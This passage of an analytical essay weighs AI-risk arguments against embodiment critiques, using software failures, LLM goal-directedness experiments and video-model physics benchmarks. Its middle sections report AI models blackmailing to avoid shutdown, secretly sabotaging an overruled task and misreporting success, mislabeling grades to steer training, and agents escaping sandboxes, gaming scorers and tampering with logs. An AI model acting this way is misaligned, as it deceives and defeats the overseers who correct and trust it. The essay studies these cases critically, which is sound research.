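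Dreyfus gave a reason to expect a system without a body to be bad at noticing problems. The hourly count may look normal while a machine is starting to fail, and the factory model may not detect the fault until the next 20 steps of its plan have gone wrong. Persistence could fail in a similar way. A model that has lost two wire suppliers may look for a third, but it may do nothing about a strike or a new safety law because it doesn't recognise either as a threat to production.

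However, Carlsmith's argument requires a system to excel only at *some* tasks that bring power. Many of these tasks involve code, contracts, money or persuasion. People do such work largely in text, and mistakes in it often produce a written complaint. A system could be very bad at recognizing a worn bearing by its sound and still notice that a bank has refused a payment.

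## How much harm have systems done without understanding anything?

A system has to notice when something has gone wrong to carry out a long plan, but some of the best-documented software disasters didn't require that ability. Worms, trading programs and social media ranking systems have all done damage, and few people would say that any of them understood what it was doing.

### Worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many people had not installed it.

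Each infected machine simply sent copies of the worm to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm* notes that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infection would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes, but the spread slowed because the copies soon used up the bandwidth they needed to reach new machines. Mistakes in the code that generated the random addresses also meant that many copies could never reach large parts of the internet.

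The Slammer worm contained no instruction to damage anything, but its traffic overloaded networks and crashed equipment. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost the use of its data-entry terminals. Many network administrators began to block the traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because by then Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

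The worm also reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003) reported that the owner's firewall would have blocked it, but a consultant's connection bypassed the firewall. The worm's traffic disabled a display of the plant's safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. OODA Loop (2003) reported that the display had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect. The reactor had also been out of service for almost a year. The worm existed only in the infected server's memory, so staff removed it by shutting the server down, and then installed Microsoft's patch. This might have been harder if the plant had been running.

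Slammer barely had a functional goal. Its copies spread from many starting points, but unlike the torpedo, which turns when its target turns, they never corrected their course. If an administrator blocked a copy, it kept sending the same message to other random addresses, and it had no other way into a machine whose owner had installed the patch.

Other malicious programs had similar or worse effects. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya disabled computers at companies in many countries in 2017. NotPetya's creators evidently meant to do damage, so a critic could say that they had the understanding and merely used the program as a weapon. That is true of most malware, but not of a case in which nobody wanted the result.

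### Trading programs

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the futures regulator, reports that a mutual fund company had started an automated program in an already nervous market to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

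But trading volume can rise without more people wanting to own the contracts. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program tries to sell 900. If trading among the high-frequency traders pushes the volume to 30,000, the program tries to sell 2,700, even though there may be no more real buyers than before. The regulators concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb large sales, especially in volatile conditions.

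Investigators did not find one program that deserved all the blame for the crash. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it and behaved much as they had on the three previous days, but their selling seems to have made the fall worse. The fall ended when low prices attracted buyers who wanted to keep what they bought.

The selling program did have a functional goal, because it adjusted its sales to keep up with the market, and it did this quite successfully. But its objective left out the price. Russell warns about this kind of omission, although here the system didn't need great ability for the omission to cause a problem.

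According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a mistake in installing software cost Knight Capital, a US broker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight used a program called a router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether the old function still worked.

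In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had switched on the old function. When orders with that setting arrived on the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because it received no signal that the customers already had their shares. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

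Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

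The counter had given the old function a simple functional goal, to keep buying or selling until an order was full. Without the counter, the function was like a furnace whose thermostat has broken with the heat on. The part of the router that did the damage was dangerous because it had lost its functional goal. Nobody at Knight wanted this to happen, and nobody had designed the program to do harm, so the case is better evidence than a worm that harm doesn't require understanding.

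### Ranking for engagement

Social media feeds are a less dramatic case, but they involve systems that learn. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) explains that platforms earn money from advertising and so want to keep people entertained, but that this aim is too general to determine which post someone should see next. Platforms therefore rank posts by something they can measure, usually *engagement*, such as likes, replies and time spent reading. A recommender system predicts how each user will respond to each post and puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement first.

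Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X, formerly Twitter, has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If these were the only two signals, a friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37. A political insult with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.86. The insult would appear first, even if every reply was a complaint.

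*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) audited Twitter's engagement ranking with 806 users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. Because the researchers did not assign people to use one feed or the other, the audit measures how the two sets of tweets differed and how people immediately reacted to them, not the effects of using a feed for months.

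The table shows the main differences, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much ratings typically vary. A positive number means the engagement ranking scored higher than the chronological list.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the political tweets | +0.24 |
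| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, overall | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a typical tweet in the engagement ranking was angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological list. That difference is noticeable, but the effect on readers' feelings about the other side was fairly small. The most telling result, in the last row, is that participants said they would rather not see the political tweets that engagement ranking selected, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with it.

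How much harm follows is less clear. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months. But people who want attention may learn to post what the system rewards, and the experiment could not measure whether ranking had already changed what people write. The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The audit is only weak evidence that the ranking changed anyone's politics, though it does provide good evidence that the ranking amplified angry and hostile content.

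Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap between engagement and what people say they value when they studied the X feeds of 715 Americans in the autumn of 2024. Posts from accounts that participants followed tended to express the participants' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the feed amplified had an average correlation of −0.15 with the participants' own. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and that the system then shows them more of those posts. They did not test this explanation experimentally, and in a repeat of the study the correlation between amplified values and participants' own was slightly positive for Republicans.

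A recommender clearly has a functional goal, since it keeps adjusting its choices to what each user does. It may also have a represented goal in a thin sense, because its scores represent predicted engagement, much as Deep Blue's scores represented how good a position was. But the scores do not represent the user's anger or opinion of their neighbours, which are effects of the optimisation, or the company's profits, which are why people built the system.

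Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, argues that this is enough for a recommender to work against its users. He calls one system *adversarial* to another if it behaves as if maximising a measure that depends on the other acting against its own considered goals. For example, someone who wants to sleep eight hours may stay up watching videos because the recommender is good at increasing viewing time. The recommender doesn't need a representation of sleep or of what the person wants. Crook adds that people may be less careful with such a system because it has no body or visible movements to make them think of it as an agent, though he admits that the evidence for this is only suggestive.

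The problem also seems correctable. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed and a redesigned ranking that made very frequent posters and toxic posts less prominent. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The redesign reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

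### Harm and resistance to correction

These cases show that a system can do harm without understanding anything, though few critics of AI risk make the simple claim that it can't. But under the standard argument for AI risk, a system will also *resist correction*, meaning that when people try to stop it, it changes its behavior in a way that makes them less likely to succeed. None of the systems described here did that. Slammer's copies behaved the same way before and after administrators began to block them. Knight's router became harder to stop only because Knight's staff had misunderstood the fault. Any resistance to correcting recommenders comes from the companies that profit from engagement.

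A fast system can still do a lot of harm before anyone corrects it. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not react to a worm like Slammer in time and that defences would have to be automatic. Once people did react, they could deal with Slammer by filtering the traffic, restarting machines and installing a repair that already existed. That is only weak evidence that people could deal with a system that would try something else when its first method stopped working.

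A critic can reasonably call all these cases ordinary engineering failures. Someone connected a line behind a firewall, left the price out of a selling program, or copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The remedies were ordinary too. According to the SEC, a simple check by a second person could have prevented Knight's loss. Engineers did not need a theory of machine goals to see what had gone wrong, and they do not need one to set a spending limit or install an off switch. On this view, the cases show why careful engineering matters but give no reason to expect machines to take over.

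This is right about the cases, and it would be a mistake to treat them as small versions of an AI catastrophe. But the remedies worked partly because each system could act in only a fixed or narrow range of ways. Once the owner of a database had installed Microsoft's patch, Slammer had no other way to infect it. Crook makes a related point about recommenders, which can choose from an enormous number of posts but cannot add new *types* of action to the ones their designers gave them. It is unclear what would happen with systems that have a wider range of actions.

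Suppose people have a 90% chance of blocking any particular method a system might use. If it has only one method, it gets through 10% of the time. If it has ten, and blocking one does not help to block the others, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. An organisation can easily prepare for just one method, as Knight did. In October 2011 the company lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. It then made changes to prevent a repeat of that exact problem, but did not consider whether some other fault could send bad orders to the market.

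But this calculation favors the system, because it assumes that ten of its methods would work and that people wouldn't unplug it after the first failed attempt. To use a second method, the system must also detect that the first has failed and find an alternative that suits the new situation. Slammer could do neither, and Dreyfus would have expected any machine without a body to do both badly. If the owner of the paperclip factory put a lock on the heat alarm, the model might ask a technician to remove the lock, or it might keep sending a command that no longer works. We can't learn from worms and routers which is more likely, but language-model agents are a better test because they can write a new program when an old one fails.

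## Do today's AI agents pursue goals, or only appear to?

A language model can describe a goal without pursuing it. A model asked to play a ruthless factory manager may write that nothing matters except paperclips, then drop the subject when the user asks for a recipe. Researchers have therefore tested whether models kept working toward the same outcome when they faced obstacles or when the wording or setting changed.

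### Measuring effort with toy blocks

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic simple tasks with toy blocks, all described in text. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so doing this well meant measuring each block several times and averaging the results.

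A model might build a short tower because it is bad at measuring, not because it made little effort. The researchers therefore tested each part of the job separately and calculated how well the model would do if it used those abilities fully. Its goal-directedness is its improvement over random choice, divided by the improvement it would make if it used its abilities fully. Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that used its full measuring ability would average 17 cm. If the model averages 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

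Most of the models scored below the maximum. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built its towers using the inaccurate measurements.

The models did better at recovering from interference. In one task, the software replaced about one action in five with a random one and sometimes added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to its replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built imperfectly under these conditions, but about as well as when building was their only task. In another test, the tower collapsed at a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on other tasks were also more inclined to rebuild.

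These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the newest ones. The reason for the missing effort is also unclear. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early may have a weak goal, or it may also have a second goal that the researchers weren't measuring.

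### The useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes shown to it in full as text. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This counts against the simplest alternative explanations, such as a tendency to move north.

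When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. If so, the goal in the instructions was competing with a tendency that nobody had asked for, though it was harmless here.

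They also trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average they placed the goal within two squares of its true position, even on the largest grids. About 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map, as if the model had been following a slightly wrong map. We would expect these results if the model represented its goal internally.

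But a network can contain information without using it. The model's choices did not change when the researchers altered the activity at single layers where they could read the map, only when they altered every layer at once. The experiment therefore makes it more plausible that the model represents a goal, but does not establish that the map influences its moves.

### When people are the obstacle

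Anthropic's 2025 report on "agentic misalignment" became well known because the obstacles to the models' goals were people. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, models from many developers sometimes behaved very badly in these fictional scenarios, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

Anthropic has since repeated the test, and no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has blackmailed anyone in it. This is a real improvement, but it is hard to know how far it extends beyond the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, reports that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those it was trained on. Anthropic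 did not train the later models on scenarios resembling the test, although their training data may have included descriptions of it, since it was public by then.

Newer models have failed more recent tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put twelve models in charge of a fictional research project whose team planned to remove part of another model's capacity for introspection. In the invented message history, the agent had objected twice, and the project leader had then overruled it and restricted where it could post. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning that if it cancelled the job, the team would restart it. The model secretly arranged for the procedure to have no effect, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

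Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. One other model interfered secretly once, and the remaining ten never did so secretly in 200 combined runs. Several of those ten blocked or altered the work without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Its objections came from the script. It read that it had a concern and continued from there, rather than developing one over two months of work.

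### A test with one sentence changed

Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues has a much better control. They asked models to label 18 transcripts by whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance. Claude had refused in all 18, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

In one version, the grader read that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour, so an honest label would make future models less likely to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. In a second version, the developers would discourage behaviour the grader labelled "compliant", and the rate of wrong labels fell to 16.7%. When the researchers left out the sentence about consequences, the rate was 27.8%. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%.

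The transcripts were the same each time, so carelessness or confusion about the question can't explain the difference. The labels depended on what effect the prompt said they would have, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

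The researchers then changed the wording to include a strict definition under which any refusal counted as non-compliant, whatever the reason. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but in another 75.6% of attempts it gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose. It therefore gave the correct label only about 18% of the time, compared with at most 14% before. It kept steering towards much the same outcome, withholding the training example, but in a more acceptable way. Opus 4.8, a closely related model, mostly stopped doing this once the definition was clear, and gave the correct label in 92.2% of attempts.

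### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the break-in happened during internal tests of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network.

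OpenAI let three outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend a total of six days on its premises. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to a summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

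The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with its logs. Unlike the worms and trading programs of earlier decades, the agents turned to a new method when the first was not enough, and they persisted with it.

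The deflationary explanation is that the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked. The tests called for hacking, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, so the surprise was whose computers the agents attacked. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still specify most of the end goals of AI systems, which then form their own sub-goals. The incident largely fits this description, since people had set up the tests and the agents worked out how to score well. The standard argument for AI risk assumes little more than that AI systems form their own sub-goals to reach the goals people give them.

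There are good reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from one incident. According to noze, the investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the record of what the agents did and why is partly unreliable. The agents also did not all behave alike. An online discussion of the investigation quotes one that worked out what another was doing, called it malicious and declined to take part. Nobody has yet shown what caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, a thorough inquiry would mean running the models again in similar situations and, ideally, retraining them without parts of their data.

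### Lessons from the apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had already warned against drawing hasty conclusions from this kind of evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned some sign language, saw a swan and signed "water bird". People took this as a new phrase, but nobody had worked out how often an ape that signs a lot would produce an apt combination by chance.

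The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Nim seemed to have learned that if he kept signing, he would get what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in AI research. GPT-4 once hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat this famous story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the models gave wrong answers after the researchers had told them to, so the result mainly shows that models follow instructions.

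They also think that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on, they may report that it resists being shut down. But a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and given information that another was better, and nobody would call that a threat. They argue that researchers should run the dessert version too.

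Summerfield and colleagues published their critique in July 2025, before most of the evidence described here, and some of that evidence meets their standards. The grading experiment has the sort of control they ask for. The results of the sabotage test include how often each model misbehaved, not just the most striking transcript, but its scenario is as contrived as any they criticise. The break-in at Hugging Face was a real event, but there is no control group to compare it with. Their complaint about words like "wanted" also applies to the verdict on the agents' motives. It would be safer to say that most of the agents' effort went into the scoring system.

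### An actor with real tools

Summerfield and colleagues also draw on a 2023 paper by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, *Role play with large language models*. On this view, a model has no single character of its own, and a prompt can make it play many. An actor who plays a gangster may break a rival's knees on stage, but we can't infer from this what the actor wants or how he will behave at home.

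Anthropic's own research provides good evidence for this reading. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the blackmail scenario, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way AI characters tend to behave in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. A name or a few stories would be unlikely to matter so much if the model simply had a fixed goal of staying switched on.

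If a model is pursuing an outcome, its behaviour should change when its actions would have different consequences, and stay much the same when only the names or tone of the story change. If it is playing a part, the names and tone should matter a great deal. Current models show both patterns. Sonnet 4 was sensitive to the name, while Mythos Preview's labels changed with the consequences. But role-play can also explain the second result, because a principled character in a story would consider the consequences too. Unless defenders of the role-play reading say beforehand which part the model is playing, they can fit a role to any behaviour, just as a careless observer can fit a goal to any.

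An AI agent that is only playing a role can still do harm, because its commands run on whatever computer it is connected to. Lynch and colleagues mention a case in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a real software project, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack would have been no less harmful to him if the agent had only been playing an aggrieved programmer.

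Whether a system is pursuing a goal or playing a role matters more for what it does later. A role may disappear when the prompt changes, so a system playing one may be easier to interrupt and less likely to work towards the same end for years. It may also be harder to predict. In another test by Lynch and colleagues, a fictional company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered the company's records to help him in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it refused to send investors a misleading notice, and in another it sent the notice but later warned them from the founder's laptop, after he had told it to stop. Such an assistant would be hard to rely on, both for an employer and for other AI systems conspiring with it. This is only limited reassurance, because software that repeats the prompt also brings back the role.

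### Goals about things made of text

All of this happened in software or to people online. The blocks in Everitt and colleagues' experiment were letters with numbers attached, and the Hugging Face agents were pursuing a score. In such settings, both the obstacle and the goal reach the model as text or data. An embodiment critic can accept that these agents have functional goals, and even that some have represented goals, but still deny that they would do as well with physical objects.

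The paperclip factory only partly resembles these tests. If its owner locked the heat alarm, a current agent might well look for a way around it. But if the wire began to come off the spool slightly bent, the agent might get no message about it, and responding would require some knowledge of how wire behaves.

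## How much of the physical world can be learned by watching and reading?

The language model in the paperclip factory was trained on a great deal of text about wire, including engineering handbooks, repair forums and complaints about tangled spools, but it has never bent any wire. If the wire comes off the spool slightly curved, the model's response will depend on how much physical knowledge a learner can get from such records and how much it can get only by handling things.

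### The kitten that rode

The best-known experiment in favour of learning by handling things used kittens. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963), in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put them in a lit drum with striped walls for about three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked in a harness at one end of a bar, while the other rode in a small gondola at the other end. Whenever the first kitten walked, the bar carried the second one round, so both saw much the same moving stripes but only the first caused the movement.

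Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could guide their movements by sight. When someone lowered a kitten that had walked towards a table, it stretched out its paws in time to meet the edge. It also avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a drop visible beneath part of it. The kittens that had only ridden did neither reliably. Apparently, seeing the world move had not been enough for them to learn these skills.

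There are three reasons to be cautious about the riding kittens' results. The kittens caught up after about two days of walking freely in the light, so they quickly acquired whatever they had lacked. Every test also required a movement, so a kitten might have seen the drop perfectly well and failed because it had not learned to connect what it saw with moving its legs. And the view from the gondola was dull. *Attention as an Alternative to Self-Induced Motion for Perceptual Behavior of Kittens* (Walk, Shepherd and Miller, 1988) reported that kittens that could not walk around still developed depth perception if they had toy cars to watch. These kittens learned by watching, though a follower of Dreyfus might still welcome this finding, since it suggests that an animal learns from what interests it.

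### Seeing the needle fall and pushing it down

A more general argument for action applies to any learner. Suppose a weather diary covers 100 days, 20 of them stormy. The barometer fell before 18 of the storms, and also on 8 of the 80 dry days. A storm therefore followed 18 of the 26 falls, or 69%, but came on only 2 of the other 74 days, or about 3%. Anyone with this diary can rightly expect a storm when the needle falls. But if someone pushes the needle down with a finger, the chance of a storm is still 20%, because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, and the finger doesn't change the air pressure.

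The diary fits the truth and the theory that falling needles cause storms equally well. To rule that theory out from data alone, somebody would have to push the needle on randomly chosen days and see what happened. Similarly, an agent that had learned only that breakdowns tend to follow the factory's heat alarm might expect to prevent breakdowns by switching the alarm off.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) presents arguments for and against the idea that a model can learn physics by predicting how videos continue. The argument against is that a child can push a toy and see the effect, but a model in training only watches, so it may be nearly impossible for the model to tell causes from correlations. The argument for is that a model couldn't keep predicting the next frame correctly without some grasp of how things fall, pour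 and collide.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because most of what people write and film records someone's interventions, often with the result and an explanation. A cookery video shows somebody turning up the heat and the milk boiling over. A school textbook may explain that pushing a barometer's needle does not bring rain, so readers need not try it themselves.

These interventions can also mislead, because supervisors don't choose at random which machines to slow down. They slow a machine when it sounds wrong, so in the factory's records slow machines may break down more often than fast ones. A learner who didn't know why the supervisors slowed them could conclude that running slowly damages machines.

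Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a system could learn from recordings how to run experiments. They trained networks to imitate an expert that first changed some variables to find out what caused what, then used the answer to reach a goal. The networks never acted during training, but afterwards they could experiment on new systems, with causal links that had not appeared in the recordings, and use what they found.

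In other experiments, two features always occurred together in the training data, like the needle and the storm, and written explanations helped the networks learn which one mattered. Language models could also follow an experimental strategy after reading a few examples with explanations. Lampinen and colleagues cautioned that active learning can be much more effective, and that it is unclear how well passive learning would work outside simplified environments.

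The experiments show that a system can learn by watching how to investigate, and then investigate later. A model that had read about curved wire, for example, could later try a different tension on the spool and see whether the wire straightened, provided that something reported the result. But the networks still had to act during the test, so the experiments don't show that a system can discover every cause just by watching.

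### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

Video contains many details of movement that people seldom write down. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model from Meta that learned mainly by watching. It learned to predict an abstract summary of a hidden part of a video instead of every pixel. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the model trained on more than a million hours of internet video.

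The developers then trained a version of it on 62 hours of video of robot arms to predict how a robot's actions would change the camera's view. They used this version to control real arms in new surroundings, where the arms gripped and moved objects. The system planned by predicting the results of different actions, although people supplied the intermediate goals.

The 62 hours of robot data are only about one part in 16,000 of the total, which suggests that watching had supplied much of the necessary knowledge. Similarly, the riding kittens needed only a short period of moving about. But the robot data was important, because the model learned from it what the arm's commands would do. A body had to collect that data, though it was not the model's own body when the model learned. If a system can learn from another machine's record of its actions and their results, it doesn't need a lifetime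 in its own body to acquire physical skill.

### Dominoes and a rubber duck

Moving objects with a robot arm requires only a narrow range of physical knowledge. Motamed and colleagues built a broader test, Physics-IQ, from 66 filmed experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes. A video model receives the opening of the film or a single frame from it, usually with a written description, and must generate the next five seconds. A program then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video and the real one. Scores are scaled so that two real recordings of the same experiment score 100.

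The best model scored 29.5 when the test appeared. By June 2026, NVIDIA's largest Cosmos 3 model scored 59.7 when given a video clip and 43.8 when given a single image, according to the company's own report, *Cosmos 3* (2026). The scores rose to 63.4 and 48.9 when the model generated several continuations and another system picked the most plausible one.

Some of the early failures were due to flaws in the test. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a duck without indicating its speed. Fifty-nine videos, including some of the same ones, contained movements unrelated to the experiment. Rädsch and colleagues corrected these flaws and changed the scoring. Six models that started from a single image scored between about 25 and 35 on the corrected test, but these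 scores can't be compared with those from the original.

The newest scores on the corrected test are higher. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports scores for the large Cosmos 3 model of 42.7 when predicting from an image and 48.0 from video. A much smaller model did slightly better, at 43.6 and 49.5, after researchers gave it a separate internal store for predictions about how the scene would develop. They raised its scores to 45.8 and 52.1 by generating ten continuations and keeping the most promising one. Video models have improved quickly, but their predictions still resemble a real recording much less than a second recording would. The scores probably understate the models' knowledge a little, because a physically possible continuation can lose marks for differing from what happened.

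### The ball that goes through the brick

A simpler test is whether a model can recognise impossible events. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests this with computer-generated scenes. In one, a silver ball rolls down a path and should bounce off a brick if one is in the way, or roll on if not. Each scene has four versions, two possible and two impossible, arranged so that a model can't tell which are possible from the brick alone or the ball's path alone.

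People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly. The best model, V-JEPA 2, got 57.5%, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers tested it, like most of the prediction models, by measuring how far its predictions were from what happened next, rather than by asking it questions. They expected the gap to be larger for impossible events. The best general-purpose model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 55.6% when asked directly. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

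An older V-JEPA model scored 98.3% on the first version of the test, which used much plainer scenes, but only 53.8% on the new one. It had evidently learned something about simple scenes that did not carry over to realistic ones. But the new test also hides objects for longer, and some of the models could take in only 16 frames at a time, so they may have failed partly because of poor memory.

A model could also contain physical information that its predictions don't reveal. Researchers look for it by training a small program, called a probe, to tell possible events from impossible ones using the model's internal activity. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies between about 55% and 68% for every model tested. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58% for a version of V-JEPA 2, although a probe could correctly identify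 a scene's visual style, out of four, about 98% of the time.

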